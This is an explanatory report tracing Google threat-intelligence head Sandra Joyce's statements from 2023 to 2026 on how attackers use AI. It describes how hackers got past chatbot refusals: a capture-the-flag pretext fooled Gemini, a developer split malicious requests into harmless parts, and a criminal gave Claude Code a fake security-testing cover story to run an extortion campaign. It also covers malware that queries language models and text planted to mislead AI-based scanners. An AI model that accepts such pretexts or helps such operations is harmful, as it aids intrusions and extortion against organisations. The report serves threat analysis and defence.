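# Sandra Joyce on Real and Exaggerated AI-Enabled Cyber Threats

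## Sandra Joyce's role and first statements on AI and hacking, 2023–2024

Sandra Joyce heads Google Threat Intelligence, which tracks the people behind cyberattacks and publishes findings about them. These threat actors, as security specialists call them, include lone criminals, gangs and state agencies. Since 2023 Joyce has commented publicly on how much they gain from artificial intelligence. At first she said they had not gained much yet. In August 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT, her investigators had not, as far as they knew, handled a single break-in in which AI mattered. By 2025 she was saying that AI made attackers faster but did not give them new kinds of attack.

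Joyce has 27 years of experience in intelligence, according to Google Cloud's speaker biography, *Sandra Joyce*. She is also a retired US Air Force Reserve officer and teaches at the National Intelligence University. Before Google, she was an executive vice president at Mandiant, a security firm that organisations call in after a breach. According to Aspen Digital, she oversaw government relations there, as well as the collection, analysis and publication of intelligence. Google bought Mandiant in 2022 and Joyce moved with it, first as vice president of Mandiant Intelligence and, by May 2024, as vice president of Google Threat Intelligence. Her analysts publish as the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). Their reports are usually more detailed than her interviews, and sometimes more cautious.

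### What the team can see

Any claim about whether attackers use AI depends on the speaker's sources. In *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence*, Potti and Joyce (2024) listed the team's sources when Google began selling its intelligence under that name. Mandiant's staff carry out more than 1,100 investigations a year. Google's defences cover 1.5 billion email accounts and 4 billion devices, and stop 100 million phishing attempts a day (phishing is sending deceptive messages to get a password or make someone run a harmful file). More than a million people contribute suspicious files and web addresses to VirusTotal, a shared malware database. Analysts also use other researchers' published work and watch the underground forums where criminals trade.

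Each of these is incomplete evidence. Investigators at a breached company find the intruder's programs and commands, but they seldom see the preparation, and a fluent phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. So a year of investigations without a trace of AI is decent evidence that no AI system was running the attacks, but rather weak evidence that no attacker had used one to prepare. Forum adverts can overstate the use of AI, because sellers advertise what they think will sell, and their products may not work or have any buyers.

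The most direct evidence of the preparation itself comes from accounts on Gemini, Google's own chatbot. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) explains GTIG's method. The team already tracks government-backed groups through technical signals and the servers and other infrastructure they use. It matches those signals against activity on Google's platforms to find Gemini accounts that belong to known groups, then reads the prompts, partly by hand and partly with the help of a language model. The result is a record of what hackers asked for, but it covers only the groups that GTIG can recognise and only their use of Gemini, not of other companies' models or models run on their own machines. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the team did this research during 2024, so Joyce's statements of August 2023 came before it.

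### The stages of an intrusion

Mandiant divides a typical break-in into eight stages, which the firm's Jim Aldridge described in a conference talk. The attacker first researches the target to learn who works there, what software is exposed to the internet, and whom an employee would trust. The next stage is the initial compromise, which Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle* defines as the point at which the attacker's code runs on a company system, usually because someone was deceived or because the attacker exploited a vulnerability (a flaw in the software or its configuration). The attacker then establishes a foothold, often by installing a backdoor, a hidden program that keeps access open.

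An ordinary employee's computer is rarely the goal, so the attacker escalates privileges, for example by collecting passwords until one belongs to an administrator. The attacker also explores the internal network and moves from machine to machine towards whatever is valuable. To maintain presence, the attacker leaves several ways back in, so that access survives if any one of them is discovered. In an espionage case, the attacker completes the mission by copying the data and getting it out of the network.

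AI could help at any of these points, and the debate over how dangerous it is centers on what kind of help it gives. GTIG separates productivity gains from novel capabilities. A productivity gain lets an attacker do a known task faster, more cheaply or more often. Phishing is a clear example. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2024*, to which Joyce contributed, describes an attacker who uses a language model to alter a genuine message so that it serves the attacker's purpose but still reads like the original. The model also removes the spelling mistakes and clumsy translation that used to expose such messages, and it lets the attacker send personalized messages to many more people. The technique is still phishing, so login systems that resist stolen passwords still protect against it.

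A novel capability allows an attack that was not possible before. GTIG's later example, which Google published in November 2025, is malware that uses AI to alter its own behaviour while it runs. Ordinary malware follows instructions that its author set in advance, so a defender who captures one copy can learn what the others will do. A defender learns less from a copy of malware that can alter its own behaviour. Even this novelty is debatable, because viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection date back to about 1990, although those disguised a fixed set of instructions and did not create new ones.

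The distinction also depends on whose capability is in question. Someone who could not write malware last year and can now do so with a chatbot has gained a new ability, even though the attacks themselves are not new to the world. GTIG classes this as a productivity gain. Its analysts compare generative AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that package known attack techniques for easy use, and Google calls AI a learning and productivity tool for unskilled attackers. That is a reasonable way to sort the evidence, but "no novel capabilities" is compatible with a large rise in the number of competent attackers, any of whom could lock a hospital out of its own records using an old method.

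### August 2023: almost nothing in the case files

Joyce's first detailed statements came on 17 August 2023, when Mandiant published an assessment of how threat actors were using generative AI. The Black Hat security conference had just hosted 17 presentations on AI in two days, most of them about hypothetical attacks, whereas Joyce spoke about actual cases. In Dark Reading's *Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now* (2023), she said that, "as far as we know", Mandiant had not responded to a single incident in which AI played "even a minor role". Reuters' *AI use rising in influence campaigns online, but impact limited* (2023) gives a slightly different version, that attackers had found no practical use for AI that "outweighs what could be done with normal tooling". This version is more careful, because it would hold even if attackers were using AI, as long as they gained nothing extra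 from it.

*Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, the assessment by Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023), shows why the care was needed. Mandiant had evidence of criminals using manipulated video and voice in business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. It had seen North Korean spies use altered images to get past identity checks. It also had signs that APT43, a North Korean espionage group, had logged on to widely available language models, but could not determine why. Between January and March 2023, sellers on underground forums advertised access to language models, as well as code that the models had written. None of this strictly contradicts Joyce, who was talking about the incidents that Mandiant's own responders had handled. But someone who read only the interview would think Mandiant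 had seen less malicious use of AI than it had.

AI had made more headway in influence campaigns, which try to sway opinion and don't require hacking. Cantos and colleagues had found AI-generated profile photos in these campaigns since 2019, used by actors aligned with ten countries, including Russia, China, Iran and Mexico. AI-altered video followed in 2021. The most persistent user was Dragonbridge, a pro-China network that Joyce said had spread to 30 social platforms and 10 languages. In March 2023 it circulated AI-generated images that portrayed American leaders negatively, and in May it used an AI-generated newsreader. Few real people engaged with the images. "From an effectiveness standpoint, not a lot of wins there," Joyce told Reuters.

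One case in the assessment fits that verdict poorly. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, with help from the Russian state outlet RT and a verified account posing as part of Bloomberg. That single image caused a brief fall in US share prices.

### What Mandiant expected

The forecasts of August 2023 were much less reassuring than the observations. Cantos and colleagues expected generative AI to speed up the adoption of AI in influence campaigns and intrusions, though they said adoption might stay limited in the near term. They thought it could "significantly augment" malicious operations, especially for groups with few resources, and that more attackers would use language models to write and improve malware. Joyce told Reuters that this was going to be a problem that "gets bigger over time", but she gave no date or measure, so almost any later event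 would be consistent with her forecast.

Mandiant's narrower prediction about influence campaigns proved more accurate. In August 2023 it had not yet seen a campaign that used a language model, but it said the tools were useful enough that campaigns could adopt them quickly. Fifteen months later, Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2025* reported that campaigns had done so, moving on from fake profile pictures to machine-written articles on fake news sites.

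John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst and Joyce's colleague, gave the clearest reason for separating forecasts from findings. He said in HIPAA Journal's *Mandiant: Malicious Actors Use of Generative AI Remains Limited* that many estimates of how attackers would use AI were "speculative and not grounded in observation". This criticism was fair in 2023, and it also applied to Mandiant's own forecasts and some of Joyce's claims about AI's benefits.

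### The case for defenders

From the start, Joyce paired a low estimate of attackers' gains from AI with a high estimate of defenders' gains. In the Dark Reading interview, Joyce said Mandiant's staff were using AI to interpret alerts about suspicious scripts, write YARA rules (patterns that identify malware files) and study smart contracts, the self-executing programs on which much cryptocurrency trading runs. Joyce also discussed the shortage of security workers, commonly put at 750,000, and asked hopefully what would happen if AI could "10x each worker", rather than the industry only training more people. The interview supports the claim that defenders had found uses for AI sooner than attackers had, but it gives no figures on hours saved or intrusions caught, so it leaves open how much those uses helped.

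Joyce argued that defenders would keep their lead because they controlled the technology. AI held "far greater promise for defenders", she said in HIPAA Journal, since they could steer how it developed. "We still own the technology," she added. This was only partly right in August 2023. North Korean hackers could use the same chatbots as everyone else, as Mandiant recorded in its own assessment, and a month earlier Meta had released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and run without Meta seeing how they used it. Ownership did bring one real advantage, since a company that runs a chatbot can see who is using it and close their accounts. GTIG's study of Gemini later relied on that kind of access.

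One of two other conversations from this period is CyberScoop's podcast *Mandiant’s Sandra Joyce on AI for cyber defense and what’s troubling CISOs*, recorded at a Las Vegas resort while Joyce still held the Mandiant title. CISOs are chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's defences. CyberScoop's summary lists generative AI's effect on the security industry among the topics, but quotes none of Joyce's answers.

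The other took place in September 2023 at mWISE, a security conference. SiliconANGLE's *Navigating the shifting landscape of cybersecurity* (2023) quotes Joyce as saying that AI had the potential to let a security worker "do so much more than they used to be able to do". Google Cloud sponsored the segment but had no editorial control. Most of the conversation was about China, which in Joyce's view had become a "cyber superpower" in two years by attacking internet-facing equipment, evading detection and exploiting zero-days (vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed). This was the most serious change Joyce described that autumn, and AI played no part in her account of it.

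### 2024: a thinner record

Joyce has few known statements from 2024 on attackers' use of AI. Google Cloud's *Learn how to harness the power of AI* advertised a talk by Joyce on "the Perils and the Promise of AI" at an online event that apparently took place that year. According to the blurb, threat actors were using generative AI to enhance malware development and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access), and Joyce's team was "encountering the use of AI in real-world scenarios". This clearly goes further than "even a minor role", but the organiser wrote the blurb as advertising and gave no cases.

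Joyce and Sunil Potti's May 2024 post launching the new intelligence product is mostly about defence. Its only test result for the AI concerns WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world in 2017. Potti and Joyce reported that a version of Gemini processed the program's entire decompiled code (code reconstructed from the finished program) in a single pass and found its kill switch, the built-in condition that stops it from spreading, in 34 seconds. Such work can take a specialist far longer. However, the test favoured the model, because researchers had found the kill switch in 2017 and written about it at length, so the answer may have been in its training data. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expected the product to be formidable but warned in TechTarget's *Google unveils new threat intelligence service at RSAC 2024* (2024) that it "could also cut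 both ways", because attackers have a history of studying security tools to learn how to get around them.

By November 2024, Google's people differed somewhat in how they described attackers' use of AI. The Google Cloud forecast for 2025 described attackers' "rapid adoption" of AI tools and predicted that companies would increasingly struggle against more frequent and more effective break-ins. At the launch, Stuart McKenzie, who ran Mandiant's consulting business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that attackers' use of AI was still at a very early stage. Computing's *Google Cloud launches 2025 cybersecurity forecast* summarized him as saying that some of the fears were a little overblown. The forecast quotes Joyce only once, on geopolitics.

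According to the same forecast, vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 were first exploited an average of five days after disclosure, down from 32 days in Google's previous analysis. The forecast does not attribute this change to AI. Joyce's investigators found no AI in their cases in 2023, so a further gain in speed would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

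## January to October 2025: faster attackers, no new kinds of attack

Joyce made her fullest case against exaggeration on 29 April 2025, in a keynote at the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry meeting in San Francisco. According to the keynote's abstract, *Beyond Speculation* (RSA Conference, 2025), the time for "AI speculation, hype, and guesswork is over". Google Cloud (2025) said she would draw on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and an analysis of how attackers used Gemini. Joyce published a written version, *Data-driven insights into AI and cybersecurity* (2025), the next day.

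In it she complained that people speculated about what AI might do one day when it was already affecting the industry. She also argued that stories about "one-off incidents" were misleading, and that security teams that followed them risked reacting to headlines. "Much of the current discourse can feel overly alarmist," she wrote. Hackers were using Gemini much as office workers do, to brainstorm and polish their work, and the familiar stages of an attack were becoming more efficient. GTIG had seen no sign of "fundamentally new attack vectors", meaning new ways of getting at a target.

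Joyce did not name any alarmists, so her charge is hard to judge. The word was her own. GTIG's analysts had used milder language in January, writing that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be" and calling anxiety about its misuse understandable.

The article's account of attackers relies entirely on Gemini. Joyce had discussed Mandiant's cases two weeks earlier, in an interview at Google's Cloud Next conference. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Google Threat Intelligence explains China's evolving cyber tactics* that Google's incident responders had not seen AI play a significant role in real intrusions. Joyce's phrase in August 2023 was "even a minor role". The newer wording leaves room for small uses of AI, but it is Mitchell's paraphrase and may not reflect a deliberate change.

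### What state-backed hackers asked Gemini

The keynote's evidence came from a study of Gemini accounts that Google had published on 29 January. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that hackers were using the chatbot to work faster and more efficiently. GTIG's analysts wanted to learn how known groups used Gemini and whether any of that use amounted to a new technique. They studied the Gemini web application, where a person types questions and reads the answers.

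The analysts distinguished two kinds of misuse. An attacker can ask a model for help, for example with code or a phishing email, or instruct a model or an AI agent to do the harm itself, for example by finding private data and sending it out. Nearly all the misuse the analysts saw was requests for help.

Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Google described four countries in detail.

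| Country | Hacking groups | Influence groups | What the hacking groups mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | 8 | Research on defence organisations and known vulnerabilities, text for phishing |
| China | More than 20 | 3 | Research on targets, scripts, help with getting deeper into a network |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed | Research on targets, help with malware, job applications |
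| Russia | 3 | 4 | Rewriting public malware in another programming language, adding encryption |

Iran's hacking groups used Gemini more than any other country's. APT42 accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian hackers' use. It asked Gemini for a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023, and used it to research individual defence experts and tailor text to an American defence organisation. GTIG counted influence campaigns separately, and Iran's produced three quarters of the prompts from all such campaigns.

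The Chinese requests came closest to live hacking. Google compared them to an IT administrator's questions about automating routine tasks, though they concerned someone else's network. One group asked how to sign a Microsoft Outlook plug-in and install it silently on every computer. It also asked for a command to reveal administrators' network addresses. Both requests make sense for an intruder who already has access to the network.

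North Korean groups asked for code to record from a webcam and code to detect a virtual machine, which analysts often use to open suspicious files in isolation. Malware that detects one can behave harmlessly until it reaches a real victim. The groups also drafted cover letters and looked up average salaries, probably for the scheme in which thousands of North Koreans take remote jobs under false identities and send their wages to the regime.

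### What Gemini refused

Gemini helped with common tasks and refused the more elaborate or openly malicious ones. Some hackers tried jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, but they only added their own requests to publicly available examples. One group got Python code that converted text from one encoding to another, but Gemini refused to write the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The group then used a different jailbreak to ask for a tool that floods websites with traffic, and left when Gemini refused again. Attempts to get help phishing Gmail users or stealing data from the Chrome browser also failed.

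Joyce told Mitchell that the hackers "tried to defeat the guard rails and failed". She said they got the same productivity gains as everyone else, but nothing "additive to their current capability". The study supports her claim about guardrails, but her claim about capability is harder to defend, because Gemini gave the hackers several versions of the webcam code and some short snippets for detecting virtual machines. This code was simple, but a hacker who could not have written it gained some capability.

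Joyce also dropped a qualification when she wrote in her article that GTIG "did not observe unique AI-enabled attacks, or prompt attacks". The analysts had reported no "original or persistent" prompt attacks, but they did describe a handful of failed jailbreaks, which they classed as a type of prompt attack.

### What the study could miss

On the day of the keynote, John "Four" Flynn, vice president of security and privacy at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, described the weakness of this kind of evidence. He expected most attackers' work to happen on customised models or on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run privately. Attackers would test the public tools but might not do the "heavy lifting" in the open, he said, according to ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two*.

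The Russian results are consistent with this. Russia has some of the world's most capable state hackers, yet GTIG found only three Russian groups on Gemini, and most of their requests were harmless. Google suggested that the Russians may have avoided Western platforms for fear of monitoring, used Russian or privately run models, or preferred another Western company's chatbot. In each case, they could have been using AI heavily while GTIG saw almost none of it.

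The prompt evidence does not cover ordinary criminals. Google relied instead on forum adverts for products such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, observed cases of doctored video and voice in payment fraud, and press reports. Even among state-backed groups, the sample probably over-represents careless ones, whose accounts are easier to recognise. Google also published percentages without totals for prompts or accounts, so readers cannot tell how much material the analysts searched before they reported finding nothing new.

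Finding nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the searcher was likely to find something. If GTIG would have a 90% chance of noticing a hacking group's novel AI capability, then noticing nothing cuts the odds that the group has one to a tenth of what they were. If the chance of noticing were only 10%, the odds would fall only to nine tenths. These percentages are illustrative, but 90% might be about right for a group that types its plans into Gemini from a known account, while even 10% seems too high for a group that runs its own model.

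Mandiant's casework makes up for part of this. A new kind of attack has to hit someone eventually, and Mandiant's staff spent more than 450,000 hours on investigations in 2024, according to the newsletter that carried Joyce's article. They had a fair chance of seeing such an attack, but not of detecting AI use in an attacker's preparations. For example, GTIG counted 75 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2024, and an investigator would have trouble telling whether a model or a person had found a given flaw.

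Joyce had decent grounds for what she said about 2024, at least for attacks that reached Mandiant's clients and for hackers who used Gemini. The same evidence is a poor guide to 2026, because hackers may be able to do more with better models than they did with 2024's. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made this point on the same panel as Flynn. According to ITPro, Leung said that AI did not yet pose a severe risk, but that "it's not just the snapshot that matters" and the trend was steep.

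*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google researchers in March 2025 (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), analysed more than 12,000 instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents that GTIG had catalogued. It drew seven typical attack sequences from them and examined the bottlenecks in each to find the stages that AI was most likely to transform. The figure of 12,000 seems to conflict with Joyce's remark that AI had played no significant role in the cases Google's own responders handled. Both can be true if AI's part was usually small, or if most of the incidents affected organisations that weren't Mandiant clients.

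### How far Joyce limited the claim

Joyce generally spoke about current threats. In the April article, she described hackers as "not yet developing novel capabilities". She did tell Mitchell that "we have to assume" attackers would use AI in their schemes, and that open models without guardrails needed watching. But when Mitchell asked what concerned her most that spring, she named the growing skill of China's hackers, not AI. She gave much the same answer in TechRadar's *China "has completed its journey to cyber superpower"*, where she discussed AI mainly as a help to defenders.

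In July, Joyce (2025) wrote in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* that attackers' use of AI was still in the "before times". GTIG had seen attackers use AI to flesh out code, produce deepfakes and improve phishing emails, but nothing like "an agentic attacker or an agentic attack", in which an AI system chooses and carries out the steps itself. She was more explicit about the future than she had been earlier: "I fully anticipate that these types of attacks are coming."

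The July article also defines a game-changing incident narrowly, as one in which AI did something that "humans simply couldn't have done". An AI system that carried out a routine intrusion into a company's network from start to finish would not qualify. According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), GTIG had found experimental malware in June that used Gemini to rewrite its own code, but the article doesn't mention it. Experimental malware is not a game-changing incident, so Joyce's statement still holds, but her readers got a less alarming picture than her own analysts had.

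### How other organisations saw it

OpenAI came to nearly the same conclusion about its own users. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted more than 40 networks, including scams and influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its latest update, reports that investigators found no evidence of new tactics or offensive capabilities in the hacking cases. OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

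A refusal may achieve little. In one of OpenAI's cases, ChatGPT turned down a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, so the developer asked for components that were not malicious in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI also found attackers who divided their work among several companies' models, which means no single company sees the whole operation. A group of Chinese-language accounts, for instance, asked ChatGPT what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

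Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed with Joyce about how attacks were changing but sounded more worried about how much. In January 2024 the NCSC had forecast that the threat up to 2025 would come from the "evolution and enhancement of existing tactics", and that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, drew on classified intelligence as well as public material. It judged a further rise in volume and impact "highly likely", according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The testing company Intertek highlighted two more of its predictions. Attackers would exploit vulnerabilities even sooner after disclosure, and by 2027 the most advanced attackers would use AI to find and exploit more zero-days. Companies that are slow to install patches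 would be in more danger even if attackers used no new tactics.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the most worrying assessment in its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025): "Agentic AI systems are being weaponized." A single criminal had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in a data theft and extortion campaign that potentially hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal gave the agent a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped collect passwords during live intrusions and analysed the stolen financial records to set ransom demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000.

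This case is hard to reconcile with the "before times". GTIG could still count it as a productivity gain, because scanning, password theft and extortion are all old methods. Anthropic wrote that the attacks would have been harder and slower for one person to do by hand, but it also called the approach "a fundamental shift" in how criminals can scale their operations. Claude Code made decisions about which data to take and how to get into networks, which is far more than answering an administrator's questions. A person still set the goals and supplied the methods, so the attack fell somewhat short of being fully agentic. One criminal was now doing the work of a team, so the classification hardly matters to the victims.

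Anthropic also investigated the North Korean job scheme. GTIG had seen applicants use Gemini for cover letters and salary research. Anthropic found workers who already had the jobs and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write to colleagues without Claude. Claude was apparently enabling them to hold these jobs, not just saving them time. Anthropic's investigators could see only Claude use, however, so they were inferring when they said the cases "likely reflect consistent patterns" across other companies' models.

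### October 2025: the examples change

By late October Joyce was giving different examples. She said in Sabin's *Axios AM Deep Dive* (2025) that Chinese hackers were using AI as "a buddy", which broadly fits the January study. But she also said that hackers had tried to use legitimate AI-powered hacking tools and that Russian hackers were experimenting with AI-powered malware against Ukrainian targets.

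GTIG's view of its own evidence had changed too. *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion piece written for the team and published in The Cipher Brief that autumn, returned to the Chinese hackers who had stopped mid-intrusion to ask Gemini what to do next. An AI agent could take that step without them. GTIG expected attackers to adopt such automation imminently, along with AI that finds new vulnerabilities. It thought they would probably avoid the mainstream public models, "denying us a means of observing their adoption". On 5 November Joyce wrote for Google that attackers had moved beyond using AI only to be more productive.

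## November 2025 to November 2026: AI-built exploits and autonomous attacks

On 5 November 2025, Joyce (2025) announced in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that threat actors had moved beyond productivity gains and were trying out "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". In January, a Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) study had found hackers using Gemini mostly for productivity gains. Joyce's new evidence came from the first *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), part of a series on how threat actors use AI, which listed five pieces of malware with what the analysts called novel AI capabilities.

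| Malware | How it involved AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Requested commands from a language model while running | In use |
| QUIETVAULT | Used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | In use |
| FRUITSHELL | Carried text meant to mislead AI-based security scanners | In use |
| PROMPTFLUX | Requested new versions of its own code from Gemini | Experimental |
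| PROMPTLOCK | Had a language model write scripts to copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

The label fit some of the malware only loosely, since FRUITSHELL used no AI itself and PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into anything. GTIG called the whole development "still nascent".

### PROMPTSTEAL: a new method for an old job

PROMPTSTEAL mattered most because it was the first malware GTIG had seen query a language model during a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, it sent requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. It requested commands to collect information about the computer and gather the victim's documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands it received without checking them, then sent the results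 to the attackers' server.

PROMPTSTEAL's method was new. It contained only requests in plain English, which the model could turn into differently worded commands each time, so security software had no fixed commands to search for. But stealing documents from a Windows computer is very old, and a competent programmer can automate it without a model. Unlike ordinary malware, PROMPTSTEAL also depended on an outside company's service and probably on stolen access tokens, which the company could cancel. Its requests did not change with what was on the computer, so the model could not adapt the theft to the victim. PROMPTSTEAL clearly fails the test for a novel capability that Joyce set in July 2025, that AI must do something humans could not.

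The announcement also drew on earlier evidence. GTIG identified APT28's use of PROMPTSTEAL in June, a month before Joyce described attackers' use of AI as still in the "before times". Some of the change between July and November was therefore in emphasis.

The November findings did more to undermine her earlier claim that hackers had tried and failed to defeat Gemini's guardrails. A group linked to China asked Gemini about vulnerabilities on a system it had already compromised, and Gemini refused. The group then presented its request as part of a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking competition, and got information that could help it exploit the system. Joyce wrote that the group kept using this pretext for several weeks. Google disabled the group's accounts and trained Gemini to refuse such requests.

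### February to April 2026: no breakthrough yet

Three months later, the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was calmer. It said GTIG had not yet seen state-backed groups or influence campaigns achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The statement did not cover criminals. The two editions are compatible, because malware can use a technique that nobody has seen before and still make little difference, but someone who read only the summaries might think GTIG had changed its mind.

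One of the new samples, HONESTCUE, got part of its code from Gemini while running and used that code to download other malware. GTIG suspected that one person or a small group with limited skills was still testing it. The malware's request to Gemini looked harmless by itself, which makes this kind of misuse hard for a model to refuse.

The February edition had better evidence about everyday misuse than the January 2025 study, which showed what hackers asked for but little of what they did with the answers. A group that GTIG calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for specific people's email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, GTIG saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

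GTIG wrote that threat actors were only beginning to show interest in agentic AI and that it had seen no evidence of agentic capabilities in real attacks. Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that a criminal used Claude Code during live intrusions, so GTIG's statement covers only what GTIG itself had seen.

Joyce was more worried by late April. In *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026), she said attackers were using AI for scale, speed and sophistication. Fully agentic attacks were not yet happening on a mass scale, but "I think we're going to see it very, very soon," she said. Intruders used to stop for days or weeks to research their next step or ask for help, but some now got guidance from an AI system during the operation. She also said GTIG had seen threat actors use HexStrike, a tool made for authorised security testing that gives AI models access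 to many hacking programs. She warned that organisations slow to install patches were "going to have a real problem".

### May 2026: the first zero-day exploit attributed to AI

Two weeks later GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a threat actor had developed with AI. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known cybercriminals, whom it did not name, had planned a mass attack together. Their script got around two-factor authentication, the second login check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. It worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. GTIG told the tool's maker about the vulnerability and thought this "may have prevented" the criminals from using the exploit.

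GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the vulnerability and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. Its first reason was the style of the script, which was as tidy as a textbook example and full of explanatory comments that a criminal has no obvious reason to write. The script also included a severity score that the model had apparently made up, since a zero-day has no official score because nobody has reported it yet.

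GTIG's second reason was the type of vulnerability. Automated testing tools are good at finding inputs that make a program crash, but this program ran as written. Its flaw was an exception the developer had built in, which undermined the login check. Language models are relatively good at spotting such contradictions because they can compare what code does with what its author seems to have intended.

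The script's style is strong evidence that a model wrote it. The evidence that a model found the vulnerability is weaker, because human researchers also find logic errors, and a criminal could have found this one and then asked a chatbot to write the code. GTIG did not cite any chat logs or confession that would show whether a model found it.

The same edition described two other cases that went further than those of February. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents recorded what they found out about the target, chose their next tool themselves and checked whether suspected vulnerabilities were real. GTIG called this reconnaissance and did not report a successful break-in.

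The other was PROMPTSPY, Android malware discovered by the security company ESET. It sent Gemini a description of what was on the phone's screen and received instructions on where to tap or swipe. Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, it could therefore respond to what it found on the device. This comes closer to a novel capability, although a human operator with remote access to the phone could do the same things more slowly. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

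### The testimony of June 2026

*Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), given to a House homeland security subcommittee on 4 June, is her fullest account of how attackers use AI. She said that over the past year adversaries had gone from productivity gains to "successfully adopting AI to significantly enhance the scale, speed, and sophistication of their operations". She most feared that attackers might find and exploit large numbers of vulnerabilities before defenders could fix them, and that cheap AI agents might let attackers operate faster than security teams could respond.

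Joyce was more definite about the May exploit than her analysts had been. They had expressed high confidence that AI was used to develop it, but she called it the "only confirmed" case of a threat actor developing a zero-day exploit with AI. She also said that Google and the software's maker had fixed the vulnerability before mass exploitation, while GTIG had written only that it may have prevented the exploit's use. In April 2025 she had complained that stories about "one-off incidents" were misleading. The May exploit was also a single incident, though by then she had several related cases as well.

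One of them concerned APT45, a North Korean group that had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. A human expert could have done any single step, but Joyce said the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". Of her 2026 examples, this one comes about as close as any to passing the test she set in July 2025.

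Joyce's most important claim was that attackers had already used less sophisticated models to look for vulnerabilities with the help of harnesses, the software they build around a model. A harness can give the model a program's code to study, run the tests it proposes, return the results and record what has failed, so the work continues without a person typing each question. "Adversaries do not require unprecedented breakthrough model capabilities," she told the subcommittee.

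If she is right, keeping the most powerful models away from criminals offers only limited protection, because a weaker model that anyone can download may be good enough. GTIG would also see less of the activity if attackers ran such models privately. Joyce's testimony supports the general point, but she did not name the weaker models or say how often they succeeded, and GTIG had not identified the model behind the May exploit. It is therefore unclear how weak a model can be and still be useful to attackers.

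### Why the absence of a breakthrough stopped being reassuring

In 2025 Joyce had treated the lack of new kinds of attack as a reason for calm, because defenders knew the old kinds and had ways to stop them. In her testimony she mostly stood by the claim that the attacks were not new in kind, but she drew a different conclusion, because many of those defences work only if the defender has enough time.

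Faster attacks can be more dangerous even if they are no more original. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a patch. If attackers need 32 days to start exploiting the vulnerability, the average in Google's older analysis, the company installs the patch 18 days before they start. If they need one day, the company is exposed for 13 days. Joyce told the subcommittee that industry standards assumed human response times and were no longer sufficient.

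She also changed how she treated gaps in the evidence. In April 2025 she had repeated GTIG's January conclusion that hackers were "not yet developing novel capabilities", which GTIG based on not having observed any. In June 2026 she said GTIG could infer that governments were doing significant research on AI-built exploits, and that she expected other AI-built zero-days to be in use already. That inference is reasonable, because a skilled attacker would remove the clumsy comments that gave the criminals away in May, but she had no observed case to support it.

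### September 2026: a mass theft in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". Its main case dated from the second quarter of the year, around the time of Joyce's testimony. An attacker who seemed to be after money had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a system of agents that searched for other organisations' login credentials. The agents collected thousands of credentials, fixing technical problems and changing their internet addresses without help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's systems. The attacker planned, built and carried out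 the theft in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

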